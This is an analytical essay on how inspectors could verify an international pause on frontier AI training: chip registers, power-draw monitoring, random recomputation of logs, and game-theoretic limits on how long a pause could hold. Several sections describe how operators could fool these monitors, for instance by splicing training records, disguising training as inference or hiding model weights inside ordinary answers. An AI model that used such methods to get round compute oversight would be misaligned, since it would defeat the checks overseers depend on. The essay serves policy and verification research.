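Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the smuggling that followed is a test of how well the chips can be tracked. In November 2025 the US Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at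 least eight smuggling networks that have each handled deals worth more than $100 million.

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $1 billion would have bought about 32,000 H100s, the number in the example. If the Justice Department is right about the value, smugglers have moved enough chips for at least one frontier cluster. The chips may have gone to many different buyers, though, and a buyer with 500 of them could not train a frontier model.

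It is less clear what became of the chips. News reports have alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no verified evidence of such smuggling, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes similar allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. These remain allegations, and prosecutions cannot show how much smuggling goes undetected.

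Tracking smuggled chips is harder in one respect than monitoring a pause agreement would be, because American officials are trying to track chips inside a country that has not agreed to the restrictions and will not let them inspect. Under an agreement, China would have accepted inspections and would have its own reason to look for secret American projects. But a smuggled chip might never appear in either country's declaration, so the longer smuggling continues, the harder it will be to draw up an accurate register.

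### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a law that would make some tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in advanced chips before export. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July amendment, extended this to a year. It also required the checks to "secure" a chip, whereas the original required the chip to be "outfitted with" them. The new wording seems to leave room for checks outside the chip.

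The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The House committee on China said the bill would require location verification, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. ZDNet Korea also said that companies could count their existing security practices towards compliance, and that the Commerce Department could waive some rules that harmed American competitiveness.

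By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to keep it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century. The chip measure would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026).

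The law would not be enough to verify a pause. It would cover only exports, leaving out the many chips inside the United States, and only the American government would receive the information. It might still get manufacturers and customers used to tracking, and reveal practical problems before a treaty depended on it.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because customers can rent computing power from another country. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. Some overseas data centres now need a licence to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips are already on site (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

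### Who would bear the cost

Chip makers have mainly argued that tracking might not work. According to Eastland, an industry group that includes Nvidia called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That argument weakened once Nvidia began requiring its own tracking software, though the software has not yet been tested against the kind of opponent a treaty would have to plan for.

The other objection, made by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, is that compulsory location checks would give attackers a new way into American chips and the systems that use them. The risk depends on the design, because a chip that only responds to a timed query gives an attacker less to exploit than one that accepts a shutdown command. Nvidia says its software is not a "kill switch". Governments that wanted to disable chips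 remotely under a treaty would have to accept more of this risk.

Nvidia doesn't charge for Fleet Intelligence, and Shepardson and colleagues expect the Chip Security Act to impose new compliance costs on the company. A worldwide register would also cost money, but the amount could be small compared with the price of the hardware. A hypothetical levy of $50 a chip would raise about $1 billion from the existing stock, and $50 is less than 0.2% of what an H100 cost in 2025.

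Delay may be a bigger burden. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia. Rudometkin said honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November export rules. He supports safeguards against smuggling and would gladly use Nvidia's software if it helped his customers get approval.

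A register of AI chips would place little burden on most data centres, because it would exempt buildings that have none. The burden would fall on owners who use AI chips for work other than developing frontier AI, such as scientific research or running finished models for customers. They would have to declare their chips, report sales and admit inspectors, who might see confidential work. Scher and Thiergart would like to exempt sites with few chips, but fear that a government could link several of them for a secret training run.

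The threshold determines how many such owners the rules affect. A university with 24 H100s would have to register under the draft treaty, which sets the limit at 16, and might have to move its chips to a larger data centre. At the speed in the example, its chips would take more than three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A threshold of 300 chips would exempt the university, but a cheat could keep several clusters of just under 300 chips off the register.

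## Whether inspectors could tell what the chips are doing

A register shows where chips are, but not what they are computing. Most plans for a pause would leave existing services running, so the chips would be in use whether or not a company was cheating. Inspectors would need evidence that the chips were running those services and not training a new model.

### The same chips do both jobs

A language model consists mainly of a huge set of numbers called weights. To answer a question, chips turn the text into numbers and combine them with the weights by multiplying and adding. In training, chips do the same, then work backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error in its output, and adjust the weights. These extra steps are also mostly multiplication and addition, which is why Scher and Thiergart consider training and answering questions hard to tell apart at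 the level of a chip.

The differences are clearer across a whole data centre:

| | Training a large model | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between chips | Thousands of chips repeatedly pool their adjustments | A small group of chips holds a copy of the model and seldom needs the other groups |
| Traffic with the outside | Little until the run ends | A steady stream of requests and answers |
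| Memory | The weights, plus working figures for adjusting each one | The weights, plus the conversations in progress |
| Stored results | Successive copies of a changing model | Answers, while the weights stay the same |

Training a model can take much more memory than using it to answer questions. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes when it answers questions, at two bytes per weight. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.6 terabytes, not counting the data passing through the model.

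Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model generates many attempts at a problem before the developer adjusts its weights, and generating those attempts is inference. A company could do this in one building and adjust the weights in another, so inspectors who found only inference in the first building would still need to know where its output went.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that no group could take part in a larger training run. Inspectors could then rule out such a run without knowing what each group was doing. The limits wouldn't stop developers from running small experiments within a group, or from generating the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on.

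### Watching the power supply

A chip's power use also reveals something about its work. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its power use while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The chip's weight updates were especially easy to recognise. The sensor doesn't rely on the chip's own activity reports, which an operator can fake.

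Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, and the software still caught at least 99% of the training in three of them. The fourth used a diluted form of training that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. According to Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, this cut detection to between 48% and 88%, but a second test that looked for each update raised it to at least 98%.

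In Kimpson's own experiment, also on one H200, the software learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, under five kinds of disguise. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is uncertain.

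The method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson let training make up about 5% of the recording that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one disguised run and gave no sign of a fault. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recording and then test the monitor with training that closely resembled permitted work.

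Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was far smaller than frontier models. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates a whole data centre and finds that hiding training from an outside meter would be expensive if the chips worked in step. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) estimate how much hidden computation is consistent with a given power reading. They report that the estimate becomes much tighter when inspectors can rerun the work the operator has declared.

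### Recomputing a random sample

Suppose a company declares that a data centre only serves customers, using one approved model. Inspectors could check the claim like this:

1. The company logs every request and answer, along with the model, software and settings it used, and divides the log into segments.
2. It computes a hash of each segment, a short string of characters, and gives the hashes to the inspectors. Nobody can practically reconstruct a segment from its hash, and any change to the segment would change the hash. The company has therefore committed itself to a log that the inspectors have not seen.
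3. The inspectors choose some segments at random.
4. The company loads those segments and the model onto a machine that both sides have checked. The machine confirms that the segments match the hashes.
5. The machine recomputes the answers and compares them with the log. The inspectors learn only whether each segment passed.

The company must hand over the hashes before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose. Otherwise it could prepare honest records for those segments alone.

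A similar check works for declared training. The machine takes one saved copy of the model, repeats the logged training and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for customers checking their AI supplier. The supplier records hashes of the model's intermediate results, and the customer recomputes only selected blocks of the model in a protected part of a processor.

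If a fraction *f* of the segments are false, one random choice misses them with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* independent choices miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so:

Chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This holds whether the log has a thousand segments or a billion. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that if only 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks give about a 96% chance.

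A small fraction of a large data centre's capacity can still be a lot of computing. At the speed assumed for the 32,000-chip example, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. One per cent of that is more than ten times the upper limit that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets for a training run. Inspectors would need about 3,800 checks over the year to have a 95% chance of catching a hidden run at that limit. That many checks would be manageable if each segment is short.

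### What breaks the sum

The formula holds only if the machine detects every false segment it examines. If it detects only half of them, the effective value of *f* halves, and the probability that 300 checks catch a 1% fraud falls from 95% to 78%.

A company could also make a false log that contains very few false segments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an attack in which someone joins records of separate, genuine training runs and presents them as one run, so that only the joins are false. If a log of a million segments had one such join, inspectors who checked 300 segments at random would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. They would need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

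A company could also cheat by writing a program that appears to train a model but loads weights prepared earlier. The trusted machine would reproduce the same result. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data, but researchers have done few experiments on these defences. The data order can't be fixed in advance when a model generates its own data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

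The most serious gap is work that never enters the log, because *f* counts only false segments in the log. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a gateway that would hash all traffic entering or leaving the data centre. If the company couldn't match some of that traffic to a logged job, inspectors would know the log was incomplete. Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor the other supplied.

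The gateway is meant to keep the results of unlogged work from leaving the building, which would make a secretly trained model much less useful. It wouldn't directly stop the work itself, and a company could still use the model inside the building and send out only short conclusions, such as the outcome of an experiment. The design also assumes that inspectors have closed every other route out of the building, which the company controls.

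Inspectors could look for unlogged work by comparing the computing recorded in the log with the amount the chips performed, but this is also difficult. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so they do more computing than the job requires. Scher and Thiergart warn that a company could hide other work in that difference. It might also claim to have run the same job several times. A monitoring processor attached to each AI chip could help by producing a "receipt" for the data the chip processed. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that somebody might still hide extra computation, for instance in inputs that are supposedly training data.

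### Results that do not repeat exactly

Honest work can also fail a strict comparison, because computers round their results and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. AI chips do vast numbers of these additions in parallel, and different software or hardware may order them differently.

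If inspectors allow for small differences, a company can hide things within that allowance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an entire model could be smuggled out of a large data centre in under three days, hidden in the centre's ordinary answers.

With a narrower allowance, inspectors could still catch many substitutions. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compare a model's output with a trusted rerun and look for more disagreement than rounding would explain. They can almost always tell from 300 tokens whether an operator has replaced the model with a heavily compressed version.

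It may be possible to remove the allowance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, repeated inference on rented Nvidia chips and got bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, software and settings were the same. One of those settings was the number of requests the chip handled at once, which a company could log as one extra number per step. A few programs for compressed models still gave varying results because the order of their additions depended on timing.

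Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces Nvidia chips' results on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a small model. With such software, inspectors might not need the same chips as the company. But emulation is extremely slow. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that it costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real chip, so it would be practical only for very small samples. These results are for inference, so checks on declared training may still need to allow for some differences in results.

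### Six layers of checking

Because each method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the American research institute RAND, proposes combining six. The paper divides the inspectors' job into four questions: whether the declared work is what the operator says it is, whether it follows the rules, whether the declared chips are doing anything else, and whether there are hidden chips. It calls the six methods "largely independent", and each could in principle answer all four questions.

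| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of what it ran | One side may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use with recomputed work | Power gives only a rough measure of computation |
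| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations, perhaps for a reward | A violator may use only a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Success is hard to predict, and other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The security features in chips are the most separate of the three technical layers, because the other two, taps and sensors, use equipment outside the chip. Taps and sensors would not require inspectors to trust the chip makers. But both would probably send their data to the same kind of trusted machine for analysis, so someone who corrupted that machine could defeat both.

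Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees, so both might fail if a government used a small, loyal and closely watched team. Foreign spies would also have fewer people to recruit. But intelligence agencies can intercept messages and break into computers, so they rely less on these employees, and they don't need the other country's permission.

In a hypothetical example, if six independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 98%. If the two off-chip layers always succeeded or failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, there would effectively be only three independent layers, and the chance would fall to 87.5%.

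Staff can also make the technical layers more reliable, because tampering with a chip or a sensor requires several people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. As AI takes over more research, a secret project may need fewer people, which would weaken the layers that depend on them.

The layers that depend on people are available soonest. The RAND researchers expect that a determined country could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

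### What inspectors would still need

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from Oxford University and published in July 2025, reached three main conclusions:

- Countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need heavy investment in equipment.
- Detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, would be very hard to verify, for political as well as technical reasons.
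- Research and policy changes now could make later verification cheaper and less of a threat to security.

The first conclusion is less encouraging for a pause than it sounds, because the agreements that countries could verify today mostly involve sharing knowledge or pooling resources. A pause would require rules about what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could not verify such rules today, but could after five years of serious effort.

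They reached that "yes" using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better methods quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty might also have to cover. If any of these assumptions is too pessimistic, verification should be easier.

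Inspectors would need a way to make companies commit to records of their work. Security features already in some leading AI chips could do this, or new network equipment could hash the traffic, as in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues later designed. Either way, Harack and colleagues say the parties would also have to build and jointly secure a neutral data centre, where machines could check the records without showing them to anyone. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware in all the relevant data centres and then monitor it continuously.

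Harack and colleagues think separate verification devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, although installation could delay their rollout. New features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. For precise checks, the RAND researchers think inspectors may need one device for every AI chip, or millions in total. Inspectors could use far fewer, such as one per rack of servers, if they accepted larger errors.

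These estimates come from a small field. Aaron Scher helped write the Oxford study, the earlier report with Thiergart and the draft treaty, and Miles Brundage helped write both the Oxford study and the RAND paper. Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. The forecast by Harack and colleagues also depends on governments deciding to do the work, and they wrote it more than a year before the US and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue.

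### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers began building parts of such a system in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with the comparison method from *DiFR* on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo hopes to make it possible to prove, among other things, that a group of chips is doing inference and not training. The firm also supplied the H200 and current-sensing hardware for Kimpson's experiment.

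Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a tougher trial on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures. The team's attempts matter because Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector, whereas a government that wanted to cheat would keep trying until something worked. Amodo describes both projects as under way but reports no results from either, and it has an interest in sounding hopeful because it builds verification equipment.

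The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues has not been built. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. None of these projects has tested verification on a working data centre at a frontier company, where thousands of chips serve many models and customers at once. Kimpson notes that inspectors there would need a recording of every kind of permitted work, but did not test how quickly the effort of making those recordings would grow.

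### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Recomputing a segment requires the model's weights, the customer's request and the company's code. A rival who copied the weights would have the model, and a rival who read the code might learn how to train a better one. Customers' requests may contain medical details or business plans. The company would have to store these requests for as long as inspectors were allowed to ask for them, even if it would otherwise have deleted them.

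The trusted machine is meant to solve this problem. The RAND researchers describe one arrangement in which the inspectors supply and secure the computers, while the company controls the building and everything that leaves it. Large amounts of secret data can go in, but only a result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. The machine can confirm that a log was accurate, or that a training run stayed below a compute limit, without showing anyone the model.

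The company might still worry that an inspector had written a test to extract a secret. It could ask to read the test first, but that would make cheating easier. Fixed tests reveal the least, but their writers have to anticipate every trick. Human experts can investigate anything odd, but they need to see more confidential information. The RAND researchers suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, since operators could wipe the systems' memories afterwards.

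Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on data that neither side can read. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model for safety. But Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such security technologies in 2024. A company might accept that risk only with a friendly government.

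Cryptography can sometimes prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Full proofs have been too slow for large models, taking minutes for one query. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to milliseconds by having the operator commit to a record of the computation and then reveal a few random entries. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove which model gave an answer while hiding the model's weights and design, with a proof that a customer could check on an ordinary computer.

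Such proofs are better suited to customers who suspect they are getting a cheaper model than they paid for. Verifying a pause also requires evidence of what a company did not do. *FlashProve-Next* would prove that a company has a valid record of the computation, but not which chips performed it, so it couldn't rule out that other chips were training a new model.

Chemical weapons inspectors have faced a similar conflict. Chemical companies keep their processes secret, and some ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore allows "managed access". When one member country demands a short-notice inspection of a site in another, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, and ask inspectors to pick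 buildings at random instead of entering them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

Two of these rules closely resemble the checks on AI. Choosing random buildings is like choosing random segments of a log, and testing only for listed chemicals is like reporting only a pass or a fail. But managed access has been tested little between hostile countries. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to industrial sites under the convention's confidentiality rules, but no member demanded a short-notice inspection of another in the convention's first 25 years.

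AI inspectors would also have a harder question to answer than chemical inspectors. A banned chemical has a known structure, so a laboratory can identify it without learning how the factory works. Forbidden AI research may involve the same operations as permitted work, so a person or program may have to examine the code to tell them apart. Anthropic does not routinely show its models' internal design even to METR's embedded team. Under a treaty with China, it would have to load that design onto a machine that Chinese engineers had helped check.

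## Whether small-scale or secret work would be caught in time

Registers and power sensors are best at detecting large training runs. Research into better training methods needs far fewer chips, and better methods eventually reduce the computing power that large runs need. Inspectors could therefore find no violations at any registered data centre while forbidden work went on somewhere else. The damage would depend on how soon they noticed and how quickly a violator could gain a lead.

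### Checking a ban on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods governments could use to check compliance with a ban on frontier research, but leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. Scher, who also led the writing of the draft treaty, considers three kinds of possible violator: a secret government project, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or hobbyists with little money.

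Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, which inspectors can look for, but many of the tests are small. Scher cites Peter Barnett's 2025 study of the methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Both figures are below the draft treaty's thresholds for registration or monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

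Some ideas need to be tested at a larger scale. Engineers report that many methods work in small experiments but do less well than hoped in large models, and Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several major innovations depends on the scale of training. A secret group with eight chips might collect promising ideas without learning which would improve a frontier model.

Inspectors could also watch the people who have the necessary skills. The draft treaty assumes there are few enough to interview. Scher uses a working estimate of tens of thousands, but his broadest estimate, which counts every software engineer, is tens of millions.

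AI systems may soon do most AI research. Scher expects fewer moral and legal objections to monitoring an AI system closely than to monitoring a person. But anyone who has an AI system can copy it, and the smaller ones run on ordinary computers. If AI ran a secret project, its chips might be the only thing inspectors could look for.

Scher proposes finding secret projects mainly through whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Governments could offer informers money and asylum for their families. They could also run stings, for instance by posing as a secret laboratory to see who would take a job there or rent it chips. Researchers keep notes and records of their experiments, so a search might turn up evidence. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for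 screening, but Scher includes them because even a weak signal might prompt a closer look.

Known AI companies would face closer and more routine checks. AI software could read their code and experiment logs and report only what looked like forbidden research. Inspectors could work on site full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Staff might use work computers with monitoring software, register research plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing. Several employees from different departments might have to regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. These would cost little, but Scher doesn't expect them to stop a skilled cheat.

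Inspectors could also use a secret group's need for large clusters to catch it, by reviewing the code for training runs on registered chips and looking for unfamiliar methods. A group that found a better method on eight hidden chips could not then use it on a big registered cluster without revealing it. The group could still use the method on hidden chips, so this check is most useful when hidden clusters are small.

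AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide from inspectors who could question staff and examine the hardware. According to the article, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, which means much of the evidence already exists. This is a good reason to think inspectors could monitor OpenAI or DeepSeek, but it is little help against an undeclared data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

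### The cost to scientific freedom

A research ban would restrict what scientists may study, write and discuss, as well as what they may build. Computer scientists often share papers and code openly, but under a ban, scientists in restricted fields would have to ask officials first. Nuclear secrecy, which Scher again cites as a precedent, covers knowledge with far fewer peaceful uses than AI research has. A technique that lets a model learn from less data could help a hospital with few patient records as much as a company building a frontier model.

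Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying the rules badly. The risk varies greatly by method. A protected channel for whistleblowers intrudes on hardly anyone, while keystroke monitoring covers everything a researcher types at work. Detecting the use of AI models for forbidden research would require screening customers' conversations, though many AI companies already screen them for other misuse.

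The number of scientists who would lose some freedom depends on how the banned research is defined, which Scher leaves open. A ban on new training methods for the largest models might affect a few thousand people. If it also covered chip design and AI research that could help someone evade inspectors, it would affect many university departments that have never trained a frontier model.

### How quickly training runs shrink

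In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. The halving time could have been anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of between about fivefold and less than twofold. The estimate covers only models released up to 2023, before AI did much of the research, so the current rate may be higher.

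The table below applies three possible rates to the run that needs 32,000 chips for 90 days.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Chips after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Threefold | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 5,300 | 890 | 150 |

After three years, the site would need about 1.7 megawatts at the threefold rate and 0.2 at the sixfold rate, instead of 45. Faster chips would further reduce the power needed. But some improvements save much more in huge runs than in small ones, so a cheat with a small cluster might not get the full benefit.

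A research ban might slow this decline. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly improvement would become about 12% a year. The 32,000-chip run would then take more than ten years to shrink to 10,000 chips, compared with about one year without a ban. Progress could slow less than this, because the people who carried on might be unusually able and AI could do the work of many who stopped. If the pace fell only with the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort would produce about a third of the progress, and the run would reach 10,000 chips in a little over three years.

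Even on the less favourable assumption, a ban that some developers evaded would gain a couple of years. It would gain less if one of them published a discovery, because the others could then use it.

### The size at which enforcement fails

At around 10,000 chips, outsiders begin to have trouble finding a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight enforcement proposals and asked how far the size of a forbidden run could fall before each type of measure stopped working. Checks on registered and newly made chips should keep working. The search for hidden chips fails first, because small sites look ordinary from outside:

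| Size of cluster | What someone outside would see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Tall cooling towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres, an unusual combination |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling equipment like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Small clusters are also hard to spot in electricity records, because a cluster of 100 H100s uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and electricity companies have millions of customers of that size.

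These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the upper end would be hard to hide. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Two of the eight proposals include no way to search for hidden chips. One is by Anthony Aguirre, who organised the 2023 letter, and Koopmanschap himself helped write the other. Searching matters most at the start of an agreement, because factory records should account for chips made later.

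Four proposals limit how much computation a training run can use. The draft treaty sets the lowest limit, which a 90-day run would reach with only 320 chips. Koopmanschap's earlier proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 3,200 chips over the same period. Aguirre's plan and one other set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 320,000 chips.

Inspectors would have a good chance of finding the largest secret training sites but little chance of finding the smallest. A low limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, can still be useful because a secret run just above it would produce a model weaker than many already in use. A violator would have to go far beyond the limit to produce new capabilities. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is easier to enforce at first, but smaller improvements in training methods would be enough to make a permitted run dangerous.

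### Breakout time

Inspectors can miss a violation for a while and still succeed if they find it before the violator gains a decisive lead. In arms control, the time a violator would need is called breakout time. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to keep breakout time, measured as the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb, at a year or more.

Suppose a secret AI project needs 12 months to overtake the leading country. If inspectors take eight months to discover it and the leader takes two months to restart work, the leader has two months to spare. If discovery takes 11 months, the leader restarts one month too late.

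Under an AI pause, breakout time could shrink even if nobody cheated, because the world might keep making chips, and a project that started later would have more of them. The Iran agreement mostly avoided this problem, since Iran's breakout time stayed roughly constant while it kept within the limits on its uranium and centrifuges.

### How long two rivals could keep a pause going

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to estimate how long a pause between a leading country and a following one could last. He took several of the model's inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Nobody has observed a pause like this, so his dates depend on those inputs and on others he chose.

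The follower in the model is six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion depends on the size of the gap, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower therefore slows down as it approaches. In the simplest version of the model:

Catch-up time = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d*

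Here *G* is the gap, *a* is the distance the follower covers each month through its own research, and *d* is the share of the remaining gap it closes each month by copying. Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's research covers 3.4 units a month, and copying closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts at 16.7 units a month and would catch up in six months if it kept that speed. But its speed drops to about 10 by the time the gap is 50 units, and catching up takes 12 months. Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up as AI improves, is also set to give 12 months.

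A leader that paused alone would therefore have about a year before the follower overtook it. If both countries paused, each would have to trust that the other was not advancing in secret. Gan gives each country these payoffs in his main example:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the rival advances | 0.6 |

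As in the two-firm example, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, unless inspections change the expected payoffs. If inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of *m* per month, and the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). If the project is discovered in time, the other country restarts its own development, both race, and the cheating country gets a payoff of 1.0.

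In Gan's model, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%. At that point, a cheater who gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not can expect about 2.5 on average, the same as from pausing. The two countries can cooperate only if the inspections needed to deter cheating cost no more than the 1.5 that either country gains from the pause. At the inspection cost Gan assumes, that requires a response window of at least 6.89 months.

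The window shrinks because Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. A follower that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, one that began a year later would need 8.61 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.74. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the necessary inspections cost more than the countries are willing to pay.

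| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
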